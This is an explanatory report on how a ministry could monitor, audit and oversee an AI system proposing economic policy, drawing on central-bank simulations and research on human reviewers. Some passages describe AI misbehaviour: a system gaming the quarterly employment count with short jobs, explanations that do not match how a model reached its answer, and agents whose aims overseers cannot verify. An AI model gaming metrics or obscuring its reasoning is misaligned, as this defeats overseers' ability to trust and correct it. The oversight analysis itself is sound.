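Suppose that 60% of low-paid workers would have a job without a subsidy, and that the ministry intends the subsidy to raise this to 61%. It actually raises it to 60.5%, which is 0.5 percentage points short of the aim. Each quarter, officials compare the employment rate with a forecast that assumes the subsidy is working as intended. When that assumption holds, the forecast is right on average, but its errors have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so a shortfall of half a point in any one quarter is only weak evidence that the subsidy is off course.

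Averaging over many quarters makes the shortfall easier to see, because the errors partly cancel out. The ministry decides that it will accept a 5% chance of raising an alarm if the subsidy is on course, and wants an 80% chance of raising one if employment is really half a point short. The number of quarters it needs is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\times 1}{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 25.$$

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. The 1 is the standard deviation of the errors, and the 0.5 is the shortfall. After 25 quarters, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and the ministry raises an alarm if the average shortfall exceeds 0.33 points.

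Twenty-five quarters is more than six years, so the minister who approved the system could well have left office by then. Halving the deviation roughly quadruples the wait. A shortfall of 2 points would take two quarters to detect, and 1 point would take seven, but 0.25 points would take 99 quarters, or almost 25 years.

The calculation is also optimistic in two ways. It assumes the full shortfall is there from the first quarter. If the shortfall grows evenly over two years and then stays at half a point, the ministry needs 32 quarters. The calculation also assumes that the forecast isn't biased, but a forecast that is always half a point too high would look exactly like a failing subsidy.

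The assumption that the errors are independent matters most. A forecast that misses a downturn in one quarter will often be too high in the next quarter too. If half of each quarter's error carries over to the next, the ministry needs about 73 quarters, or 18 years.

An AI-generated policy may also change before supervisors can finish testing it. Over 25 quarters the system could propose 25 different rates, and the ministry would probably replace the model at least once. The test would then measure how successive systems performed on average, and the minister would learn little about the current one.

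If the ministry accepts weaker evidence, with a 20% risk of a false alarm, it needs only 12 quarters. That risk may be reasonable if an alarm leads only to an inquiry, but it's harder to justify if an alarm ends the subsidy.

### Choosing who gets the subsidy by lot

Much of the wait comes from comparing a single national figure with a forecast. The ministry could instead randomly select the low-paid workers for whom employers can claim the subsidy, then compare their employment rate with that of the low-paid workers not selected. A recession would affect both groups, so the difference would still reflect the subsidy.

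With the same 5% and 80% standards, the number of people in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{0.005^2} \approx 119{,}000,$$

where $p_1 = 0.60$ and $p_2 = 0.605$ are the employment rates without and with the subsidy, and 0.005 is the shortfall of half a percentage point. The ministry needs about 238,000 people in total, but it can detect in one quarter what would otherwise take more than six years. It could use tax records for this, as long as they cover everyone in both groups.

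The one quarter has to come after the subsidy has had time to work, because a random draw doesn't make employers respond any faster. The ministry also has to compare everyone it made eligible with everyone it didn't. If it counted only the workers whose employers claimed the subsidy, it would be comparing people who found jobs with people who may not have.

A harder problem is that employers might hire eligible workers instead of ineligible ones. If the subsidy raises employment by 0.25 points among eligible workers and lowers it by 0.25 points among the rest, without changing total employment, the comparison still shows a gain of half a point.

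Randomising by area would reduce this problem, because everyone who competes for the same local jobs would be in the same group. However, people in one town share the same employers, so 1,000 workers in one town provide less information than 1,000 workers spread across the country. Statisticians multiply the sample by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of people in each area and $\rho$ measures how similar their outcomes are. With 1,000 low-paid workers per area and a $\rho$ of just 0.01, the multiplier is about 11. Each group would need about 1.3 million people in roughly 1,300 areas, which is more than many countries have. Comparing how employment *changed* in each area would reduce the number, since it removes lasting differences between towns.

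A ministry that doesn't want to exclude anyone permanently can stagger the subsidy's introduction. It draws lots to decide which areas start now and which start a year later, and uses the waiting areas as the comparison. The comparison ends when the last area joins, so a one-year delay is too short to measure an effect that takes two years to appear. Employers in the waiting areas may also postpone hiring until the subsidy reaches them, which would make it look more effective than it is.

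The ministry could also test the AI system itself by letting it set the rate in some randomly chosen areas and using a fixed rate in the others. This would be worth doing because a fixed set of tax rates apparently did just as well as the AI Economist's planner in one simulation. But the difference between two versions of a subsidy is probably smaller than the effect of having one at all, and detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many people.

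None of this is possible for the main interest rate, because a central bank sets a single rate for everyone who uses the currency.

### Checking every quarter

A ministry will probably check the figures every quarter rather than wait six years. If officials repeat the 5% test each quarter on all the data so far, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Over 25 quarters, the chance of at least one false alarm would be more than one in five, even if the subsidy worked as intended.

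Factories face a similar problem when they check whether a machine has drifted out of adjustment. One common solution is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. For the subsidy, officials would keep a running total

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + d_t - 0.25),$$

where $d_t$ is the shortfall in quarter $t$, in percentage points. They subtract 0.25 each time, half the shortfall they want to detect, so that the total tends to fall back when the policy is on course. They raise an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold.

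If employment is 1.25 points below forecast in the first quarter, the total is 1. If it is 0.5 points above forecast in the next quarter, the total falls to 0.25. A shortfall of 1 point in the third quarter brings it back to 1. Recurring small shortfalls will eventually push the total over the threshold, even if none would attract attention alone.

The threshold determines how long the ministry waits and how often it raises a false alarm. The averages below come from a standard approximation and assume independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point.

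| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Delay for a 0.5-point shortfall | Delay for a 2-point shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 quarters | 6 quarters | 2 quarters |
| 4 | 77 quarters | 13 quarters | 3 quarters |
| 6 | 251 quarters | 21 quarters | 4 quarters |

With a threshold of 4, the ministry would notice a half-point shortfall after a little over three years on average and raise a false alarm about once every 19 years. These delays are averages, so they aren't directly comparable with the 25 quarters needed for an 80% chance of detection. If errors carry over from one quarter to the next, false alarms will be more frequent than the table shows.

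The right threshold depends on how much harm a late alarm would do compared with an unnecessary one. That is a matter of judgment, and the ministry should decide it before the first figures arrive. Once the total stands at 3.8, officials who support the subsidy have a reason to argue for a threshold of 5, and opponents for 3. Either group could make a respectable case, but the false-alarm rate in the table would no longer apply, because it assumes the threshold was fixed in advance.

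### An early warning at the ECB

AI might also shorten the delay by making better use of early data. An article in The Wall Street Journal argues that AI will make economic policymaking more accurate, especially at central banks, which have long relied on late and incomplete information. The ECB already uses a machine-learning model of inflation risks to support its decisions, although people still make them.

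The model uses 60 variables covering inflation expectations, cost pressures, economic activity and financial conditions. It is a quantile regression forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree groups past periods by the values of these variables. The model then finds the past periods that most resemble the present and uses the spread of inflation that followed them to forecast a range of likely inflation rates. ECB staff update this forecast several times a quarter, whereas the official projections come out once a quarter.

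Arce and colleagues compared the two for core inflation, which excludes energy and food, in each quarter of 2025. In the second and fourth quarters, the model's range was mostly or entirely above the official projection, which suggested that inflation would be higher than projected, and it turned out 0.2 percentage points higher. The projection was closer to the actual result when it was near the middle of the range.

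This is encouraging but very little evidence. Coin tosses would correctly predict whether inflation would be above or below the projection twice in a row one time in four. Even if all four quarters count as correct yes-or-no calls, coin tosses would match that record one time in 16. To distinguish a model that is right 70% of the time from a coin toss, by the same 5% and 80% standards as before, the ECB would need about 37 independent calls, which would take about nine years at one per quarter.

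Two of the people who reported these results, Lenza and Paredes, also helped to develop the model. Their earlier paper with Moutachaker, *Density forecasts of inflation*, modestly describes the model as "competitive with" the best linear models and with survey forecasts.

More importantly, the model can indicate that inflation will probably exceed the projection, but not whether the policy is off course. The cause might be an interest rate that is too low, a rise in wages or a poor projection. Arce and colleagues use the model to identify which variables are driving the risk, and in 2025 these were mainly wages and firms' plans for their selling prices. This helps supervisors narrow their search for the cause, but to judge the policy they would still need to estimate what inflation would have been under a different one.

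### Breaches that show at once

Supervisors can notice some problems almost immediately because the labour ministry controls the subsidy and knows its exact value without needing statistics. If the ministry has capped the subsidy at 40% of wages and the AI system proposes 45%, a simple program can reject the proposal before anyone receives a payment. The program can also reject a rate change larger than the permitted amount, a payment that would exceed the budget, or a proposal from an unapproved version of the model.

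Claims data fall in between. If the system has started to encourage short jobs timed around the quarterly count, the ministry may need years to see the effect on employment, but it can see within months how many subsidised jobs lasted less than four weeks. It has a record of every claim, so it doesn't have to estimate the number from a survey. If it sets a limit in advance on the share of subsidised jobs that may be that short, say 10%, it can treat anything higher as a breach.

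Such limits are useful only if they relate to the policy's purpose. An AI system could keep the subsidy between its floor and its ceiling for six years while employment stayed half a point short of the aim, and no limit on the rate would reveal the shortfall. A breach may also be harmless. In a sudden recession, a rate of 45% might have been the right one. The ministry would learn of the breach on the first day, but it would learn whether the rate was right only years later, if at all.

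## What information do supervisors need, and how can they audit a proposal?

A program that enforces limits on subsidy rates can reject a 45% subsidy, but it doesn't test whether 32%, well within the limits, is a good rate. When the AI system proposes 32%, the minister can judge that rate only by the information that comes with the proposal and by tests that people have run on the system.

### What should come with the proposal

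| Information | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|
| The aim exactly as the system received it, with any formulas and weights | An aim that omits something, such as how long jobs last |
| The data as they stood that day | Advice that relies on outdated, missing or later revised figures |
| The model version and the full prompts | A change in advice that comes from software or wording |
| The alternatives that the system rejected, with their scores | A narrow search, or a winner barely better than a cheaper option |
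| The uncertainty around each estimate | A proposal that works only if one forecast is exactly right |
| Expected gains and losses by group | An average gain that hides losses |
| A dated forecast in numbers | A claim of success that no result could contradict |

The prompts can matter more than the data. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulates the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. Language models play its twelve voting members, each with a written description of a real policymaker's career and views. In a scenario where employment falls while inflation stays high, the interest rate ends the year at 4.06% when four of the twelve seats go to policymakers known for worrying about inflation, and at 2.38% when four go to policymakers who worry more about jobs. The economic data are identical in both cases, so the gap comes from the descriptions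 of the members.

A supervisor would also need a version number on each result to know which one to use, because changes to the software can change the results. In an earlier draft, the simulated Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in 2026, sided with the members who wanted lower rates. In the July 2026 paper he wants no change, and the researchers attribute the earlier result to the way the old software represented him. The July paper still seems to mix results from the two software versions. The text gives the response to a new oil shock as about 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) with Jerome Powell as chair and 12 with Warsh, but a table in the appendix shows 37.5 and 40.

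Saved data allow a fair review later and help officials spot poor inputs. The simulation compiles regional briefings from web searches, and its July 2025 briefing on the Dallas region reported a March surge in Texas tax receipts. Officials could not tell from a proposed interest rate alone that some of the news behind it was four months old.

A model's own confidence score is a weak guide to uncertainty. In April 2026, the simulated members recommended rates up to half a percentage point apart, yet their average confidence was always between 80% and 85%. The ministry would learn more by running the system many times and recording how much the proposed subsidy varies.

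Supervisors need results by group because an average can hide differences between groups. If employment rises by 2 percentage points among half of low-paid workers and falls by 1 point among the rest, the overall rate still rises by half a point.

Finally, supervisors need forecasts that are specific enough to test. "More low-paid people will find work" is too vague. A useful forecast would give a two-in-three chance that, if the subsidy is 32%, the employment rate among low-paid people will be between 60% and 62% in the last quarter of next year. One miss would prove little, but if half of such forecasts missed over several years, rather than the expected third, the ministry would know the ranges were too narrow.

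### Evidence from outside the system

Suppose the AI system tries 20 subsidy rates in its simulator and proposes the one with the largest estimated gain in employment. Suppose none of the rates affects employment, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to raise employment by about 0.9 points, because the search selects the estimate with the largest positive error. The exaggeration grows as the system tries more rates, so a supervisor needs to know how many it tried. A second estimate, from data or a model not used in the search, would not have this bias.

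An outside check also guards against a systematic error in the simulator, which would affect both the policy and the system's own assessment of it. Asking another language model to check the result may not help much if both models come from the same company and learned from similar text.

### Replaying the past

The most common audit is a replay, or backtest, on past data. Kazinnik and Sinclair replayed 218 FOMC meetings from February 2000 to June 2026. For each meeting, the system received economic data as published at the time, the actual list of members, and the interest rate and statement from the previous meeting. Each simulated member recommended a rate. The members then discussed the economy, stated the rates they now favoured, and voted on the chair's proposal. If a majority voted against it, the median of their preferred rates applied.

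The simulated decision differed from the real one by 8.3 basis points on average. This difference is hard to interpret without a simple rule to compare it with, though it seems small given that the Fed usually moves its rate in steps of 25 basis points.

| Method | Average error, all 218 meetings | Average error, 74 meetings with a change |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 12.8 |
| Mechanical vote on the same members' opinions | 7.5 | 13.6 |
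| Always forecasting no change | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 35.0 |

Forecasting no change does quite well because the Fed left rates alone at 144 of the 218 meetings. The simulation's main advantage is at the other 74, where it got the direction right 92% of the time. Discussion among members didn't make the forecasts more accurate, since a mechanical vote on their initial opinions did about as well. The researchers acknowledge this and find that discussion mainly reduces dissent.

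An audit result can also go out of date within months. In March, *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, by the ECB economist Holm-Hadulla (2026), reported that the simulation's error was 29% smaller than that of the mechanical vote benchmark. By July, the benchmark's error was slightly smaller than the simulation's.

Replaying past decisions with a language model also risks look-ahead bias, because the model may have learned the outcomes in training. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked the model to recall each decision without any economic data, it gave the right rate change for 97.2% of meetings. They argue that the simulation still doesn't rely on memory. Its average error was 8.2 basis points for the 196 meetings before the model's training data ended in October 2023, and 9.1 for the 22 meetings afterwards. Nine of its ten largest errors were at meetings where the model had recalled the decision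 correctly.

The second argument is fairly good evidence that the simulation doesn't just copy remembered answers. The first is weaker because 22 meetings is a small sample. Given the reported statistics, the true gap in accuracy could be around 5 basis points.

On the later meetings, the only ones the model could not have memorised, the simulation had no clear advantage over always forecasting no change. Every rate change in that period was a cut, and the cuts totalled 1.75 percentage points, so forecasting no change would have been off by about 8 basis points per meeting on average. That error is slightly smaller than the simulation's, although the no-change forecast would have missed every cut.

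In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found a much larger drop in accuracy. Every hour from May 2024 to June 2025, they asked GPT-4 Turbo to forecast US inflation before anyone knew the results. They also asked it to "forecast" inflation from 2019 to April 2024 while ignoring anything it knew about later events. They compared both sets of forecasts with the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's estimates of current inflation. The model did worse than these estimates in both periods, but the gap was much smaller for the earlier period. Its real forecasts for the months ahead also barely reacted to changes in inflation. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model by late 2026, but newer models are open to the same bias.

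Telling a model to ignore what it learned in training doesn't solve this. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports that Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that language models often reproduce past economic figures almost exactly, even when researchers hide identifying details or forbid the use of later information.

### What a match with the Fed can't show

Even a perfect replay would show that the simulation predicts the Fed's decisions, but not that those decisions were good. In January 2022 the Fed kept its rate near zero, at a midpoint of 0.125%, while the simulated committee chose 0.42%. This gap is one of the twelve largest errors in the replay. But if the Fed was too slow to respond to inflation that winter, the simulated committee's higher rate was the better policy. Similarly, a system that predicted every past decision of the labour ministry would repeat the ministry's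 mistakes.

To judge the policy itself, auditors would have to estimate what inflation and employment would have been under the simulated interest rates. The replay avoids this by returning to the actual rate before every meeting. In an earlier test, Kazinnik and Sinclair fed each simulated decision into the next meeting for 214 consecutive meetings, so errors could build up, and Holm-Hadulla notes that accuracy was much lower. That test still used historical economic data, so the simulated rates never affected inflation or employment.

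Holm-Hadulla also criticizes the simulation for reducing monetary policy to a single number. A real committee also decides what to say about future rates and whether to buy bonds. When members disagree only about the level of one rate, the median preference beats any alternative in a majority vote. With several issues, there may be no such winner. Majorities can prefer package A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the result may depend on who decides the order of the votes.

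He also criticizes the simulation for giving every member the same information. Real policymakers read different newspapers and reports, which can lead them to different beliefs about the economy. If a ministry wants several AI agents to check one another but gives them all the same briefing, a mistake in it can mislead all of them.

### Rival models and silent trials

Auditors can test an untried policy, such as a proposed subsidy, by calculating its effects in a rival economic model that other people built on different assumptions.

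Suppose employers would hire 100,000 low-paid workers a year without a subsidy, and the ministry plans to pay €2,000 per hire. The AI system's simulator predicts 5,000 extra hires. The ministry would then pay €210 million, or €42,000 for each extra hire. If a rival model predicts only 2,000 extra hires, the total is €204 million, and each extra hire costs €102,000. The minister can see from this comparison that the case for the subsidy depends on how strongly employers respond, but not which model is right. Agreement between the models would be encouraging only if they didn't share a doubtful assumption. Researchers could also train a system in some economic models and test it in others, for example using the six simulators that Dubey and colleagues connected to a language model.

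In a silent trial, the system runs alongside the existing policy without affecting it. Each quarter it proposes a subsidy rate, and officials save the proposal but continue to set the rate themselves. After a year they would know whether the system handles late or missing data, how much its advice fluctuates, and how often they would have refused it. The trial can't show how employers would have responded to the proposed rates. The ministry can partly make up for this by also asking the system to forecast employment under the rate officials chose, which it can later check against the actual figures.

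The hourly inflation forecasts of Alam and colleagues were a silent trial of this kind. Kazinnik and Sinclair started another on 10 April 2026, when they recorded forecasts for the year's remaining FOMC meetings. The first two forecasts implied a cut in April and a rise in June, but the Fed held its rate both times. After correcting the software, they reran the forecasts for both meetings and got two holds, which they rightly describe as retrospective. From July onwards, they planned to store each forecast in a public repository five to seven days before the meeting so that anyone could check its date.

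Their paper of 12 July lists a forecast of 3.583% for the meeting later that month. The Fed kept its range at 3.5–3.75%, as ABA Banking Journal's *Divided FOMC holds rates steady* (2026) reports, so the forecast was only about 4 basis points from the midpoint, but a forecast of "no change" would have been exactly right. For September the paper lists 3.75%, halfway between no change and a quarter-point rise. The Fed did raise its rate that month, according to MundoNow's *Fed Holds Interest Rates Steady at 3.75%-4%; Two Officials Back Hike* (2026). By the researchers' scoring rule, 3.75% counts as a correct forecast of a rise, but 3.74% would have counted as a wrong forecast of no change. A ministry should ask for a clear prediction of direction as well as a number.

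### Changing the inputs

Auditors can also change one input at a time and see whether the advice changes sensibly. If they raise the unemployment figure for low-paid workers, a system whose goal is to increase employment should normally not propose a smaller subsidy. If they change only the order of the paragraphs in the briefing, the proposal should stay the same apart from random variation.

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) applies this idea to economic forecasts. In one example, a model receives figures for growth, inflation and the interest rate in May 2005 and has to forecast the interest rate a year later. The prompt forbids it to use anything else it knows about events after May 2002. A second prompt keeps the figures and the 2002 limit but sets the forecast far in the future. If the model obeys the instruction, the change of date should make no difference. To check this,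 the researchers run each prompt many times and compare the spread of the forecasts.

None of the tested models passed. The results are preliminary and come from one strict style of prompt, but the method takes few resources and doesn't require access to the model's inner workings. If a model fails, that casts serious doubt on any replay that uses that model, though the researchers point out that passing would not prove it ignores later information.

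Kazinnik and Sinclair's political-pressure experiment works in a similar way. In the simulated meeting of July 2026, the President demanded a rate of 2.625%, a percentage point below the current one. In one version, only the chair gave in, and the other members didn't know about the demand. Even when the chair proposed 2.625%, the final rate was 3.80%, compared with 3.81% without pressure. Most of the other members voted against the proposal, so the rate defaulted to the median of their preferences.

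In another version, every member read about the President's public campaign. The text contained no new economic information, but the final rate was about 10 basis points lower than with private pressure on the chair. When the President demanded a rise, the public campaign raised the rate by a similar amount. The voting rule couldn't prevent this, because the members' own preferences had changed.

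The researchers conclude that committee rules can block a captured chair but not public persuasion. This holds in their simulation, but the protection depends on a median rule they wrote themselves, and Holm-Hadulla's point about several issues suggests that it could be weaker in a real committee. Their finding that political text with no bearing on the economy moved the advice is more useful for an audit. The labour ministry could check for the same weakness by adding to the briefing a newspaper article in which the prime minister calls for a higher subsidy. If the proposed rate goes up, the system is responding to something outside its stated aim.

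### How far explanations help

A supervisor could ask the system to explain its proposal. The explanation may contain claims that officials can check, such as that hiring has fallen, and it may suggest which inputs to change in a test. It is much less useful as evidence of how the system reached its answer.

A language model's written reasoning is not a dependable record of how it reached its answer. Eliseev and Seleznev give an example in which a model called Kimi-K2 Instruct forecast an interest rate of 5% for May 2006 and gave four reasons, which it described as "based only on information available through 15 May 2002". The Fed's target rate in mid-May 2006 was 5%. The forecast could have come from sound reasoning or luck, but the explanation would read the same if the model had remembered the answer.

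Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that the problem could go deeper than unreliable explanations. Economists use the term asymmetric information when one side knows facts that the other doesn't. For example, a borrower may know that his business is failing, and the bank would understand if he told it. Under what Brunnermeier calls *asymmetric understanding*, telling wouldn't be enough, because an AI agent acts on patterns that people can't fully translate into their own concepts. The agent, however, can learn how people think and respond. As a result, people can't verify from outside whether it is pursuing the aims they gave it.

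Brunnermeier worries mainly about AI traders that can anticipate a central bank better than it can anticipate them. He thinks central banks should respond by replacing finely tuned policies with blunt, robust rules. For the hiring subsidy, this could mean a fixed rate that changes only when unemployment crosses a published threshold. Officials could check such a rule without understanding any AI system, but the ministry would lose some of the flexibility that led it to use AI. Brunnermeier calls his proposals speculative and thinks the benefits of AI in finance will probably outweigh the risks.

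The University of Chicago economist Rajan, who also spoke at the conference, asked in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"* whether people are easier to explain than AI systems, or more reliably aligned with others' aims. Banks don't know exactly why a trader makes a decision either. They manage the risk with collateral, supervision and rules that make people share in the losses they cause. Brunnermeier accepts that opacity doesn't remove institutional accountability. On this view, a ministry could hold an opaque system to account by its results and by records of how people used it.

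Judging a system by its results works well when the results come quickly and in large numbers. A bank that makes thousands of loans will soon find out if too many borrowers default. The labour ministry gets only one employment figure a quarter and may need more than six years to detect a half-point shortfall. It could hold back part of the supplier's fee until the forecasts prove accurate, but most of the evidence would arrive after the contract had ended.

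### Records of who used what

Good records let supervisors find out what happened long before they know whether the policy succeeded. Mustacchi argues that when AI plays a material role in an analysis, a central bank should be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it and what limitations they found. The record should also show whether anyone questioned or overrode the result, and who took responsibility for using it. She doesn't think every technical output has to be public.

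In the labour ministry, such a record could show that an analyst warned about employers delaying hiring and that the warning never reached the minister. It wouldn't explain why the model proposed 32%. Auditors would have to investigate that by rerunning the saved model with the saved prompts and data, then changing one input at a time. They couldn't do this if the ministry rented the model from a company that later withdrew it, so the contract has to guarantee access to old versions.

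Supervisors can do none of this unless they know that a policy came from an AI system. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports mounting concern that AI could make US agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. In an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), the law professor Bridget Dooling notes that anyone who wants to challenge a US regulation because an agency used AI improperly must first know that AI helped write it. Agencies don't disclose this for specific regulations, and AI-generated text can pass as human writing.

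Courts also tend to presume that officials have done their work properly. Dooling argues that this presumption was perhaps acceptable while people could assume that agencies controlled the writing of their own rules. The use of contractors had already weakened that assumption, and she thinks AI destroys it. She accepts that AI can legitimately help with a regulation, but believes people should make the policy decisions.

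Her argument is strongest for the long explanatory text that accompanies a US regulation. Little may be lost if officials chose the policy and a model only tidied the sentences, but if the model supplied the reasons, the agency may be defending a justification that no official ever held. Readers can't tell from the published text which of these happened, but the agency can if it recorded at the time which passages a model drafted and who decided to keep them.

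## How often do human reviewers catch a wrong recommendation?

Records can show that an official reviewed a proposal, but not whether the official would have noticed a mistake in it. Nobody appears to have published a field study that measures this for AI-generated economic policy. The evidence comes from other decisions, mostly about individual people, such as which families a child-welfare agency investigates or which defendants a judge releases before trial. In these settings, some reviewers correct more than half of a system's mistakes, while others do worse than chance.

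### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

A reviewer's *hit rate* is the share of wrong recommendations they reject, and their *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound ones they reject. A reviewer can easily do well on one of these alone, by rejecting everything (a hit rate of 100%) or approving everything (a false-alarm rate of zero).

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations about which employers qualify for the hiring subsidy, and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% catches 30 of the wrong recommendations and misses 20. She also rejects 95 of the 950 sound ones, so only 30 of her 125 rejections (24%) are correct.

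That is better than chance, since someone who rejected 125 recommendations at random would catch only about six of the wrong ones. Random rejection gives a hit rate equal to the false-alarm rate, in this case 12.5%. The reviewer's judgement adds something only if her hit rate exceeds her false-alarm rate.

Her rejections also look better or worse depending on how often the system is wrong, even if her own two rates stay the same.

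| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Caught | Sound ones rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 99 | 6% |
| 50 | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |

If the ministry judged the reviewer only by how many of her rejections proved right, her record would get worse each time the supplier improved the software. Whether her rejections do more good than harm also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

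Calculating either rate requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Researchers have decided this in different ways, which is one reason their results are hard to compare.

### When reviewers can see what the system got wrong

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced software to help staff on its child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses this fault to study how staff respond to errors, with data on 11,802 calls from 2015 to 2017.

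The software condenses hundreds of pieces of official data about a family into a score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk that a child will be placed outside the home is very high, it adds a "mandatory" label, and the call worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A fault caused some facts about families to reach the model as zeros. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen.

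Staff investigated 66% of all calls that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that should not have carried it. They therefore rejected 43% of the wrong labels (the hit rate, if we treat labels as recommendations) and fewer than 34% of the correct ones (roughly the false-alarm rate). Staff could tell some of the wrong labels from the right ones, though far from all. The false-alarm rate may overstate their mistakes, because rejecting a correct label can be the right decision. The caller may have explained something that the software doesn't know, or the agency may have visited the family recently.

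The workers did better when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the rest. So the call workers were picking out families that more often turned out to need help.

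De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that staff heard the calls themselves and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the model's inputs were not. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed. The researchers don't know whether people hired later would do as well.

The workers seem to have corrected individual scores without discovering the underlying fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the software's inputs might have helped them discover it, but might also have led them to trust the display and stop checking the records. A ministry's reviewers can likewise handle single cases well without anyone realising that the system is broken.

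### When the mistake is about the future

Bail judges also have information that the software lacks, but most of them use it badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges who decided 37,855 cases in a large US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm estimated how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of all recommendations and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

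It's hard to say which of these overrides were mistakes. A detained defendant can't miss a court date, so nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Similarly, a ministry that rejects a recommended subsidy rate doesn't learn what effect that rate would have had.

The researchers got around this by using the fact that the court assigned judges to cases almost at random. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases show how often such defendants miss court or are arrested again. The researchers used this to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those released miss court or are arrested again. If the algorithm would also have released 80% but with a rate of 16%, the judge's overrides raised the rate by 2 percentage points.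 Because the release rates are equal, the difference reflects which defendants the judge chose to release, not how strict or lenient the judge was.

On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm.

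The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed mainly in how they used facts the algorithm ignored. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings such as a threat to a witness. In a survey, the worse judges said demographic factors such as race mattered more to them, while the better judges put more emphasis on mental health, drug use and money.

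The judges and the Allegheny County call workers had to find different kinds of mistakes, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. The call workers could check a score against correct records, while the judges had to predict what a person would do, which they could not look up. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly observe that people can see when an image classifier has labelled a dog as a cat but are less reliable at forecasting which children are at risk.

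An economic reviewer will face some errors that are easy to spot and others that are not. An official reading a subsidy proposal can notice that an unemployment figure is three months old or that the AI system doesn't know about a factory closure. But if the system's hiring forecast is 1 percentage point too high for some subtler reason, the official can only check it against another forecast.

### Who is better at the task?

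Reviewers tend to improve on an AI system if they are better at the task than it is. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

Effects are measured with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. When people alone did better than the AI system alone, the combination outscored people alone by 0.46, but when the AI system alone did better, the combination scored 0.54 below it. Across all the experiments, the combination outscored people alone by 0.64 but scored 0.23 below the better of the person or the AI system alone.

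In one group of experiments, the participants came from the same pool and used an AI system that was right 73% of the time in each task.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The AI system got 27 of every 100 bird photographs wrong. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when people made the final choice, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 mistakes (63%). With the hotel reviews, accuracy fell by 4 points, so people must have replaced more right answers than wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI system.

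This is a discouraging result for economic policy if AI systems become better than officials at forecasting. An AI system's advice could improve officials' decisions, but those decisions could still be worse than if the officials had simply followed the advice. Nobody yet knows whether an official or an AI system is better at choosing a subsidy rate, because nobody has compared them on real outcomes.

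*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists each evaluated 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. A ministry therefore can't assume that an economist who would have chosen a good rate unaided will reject a bad one recommended by an AI.

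### Language models, and less time to check

Most of this evidence is about older software that predicts a number or picks a category. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, and found much the same pattern. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move an average person to about the 70th percentile of people working without AI. But in the 171 results that also tested the AI system alone, people with AI scored an average of 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

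These figures warrant caution because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. The results also mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, and they vary a lot between experiments. Still, the pattern is very similar to the earlier one, even though the two analyses have almost no studies in common and the earlier one didn't rely on AI agents.

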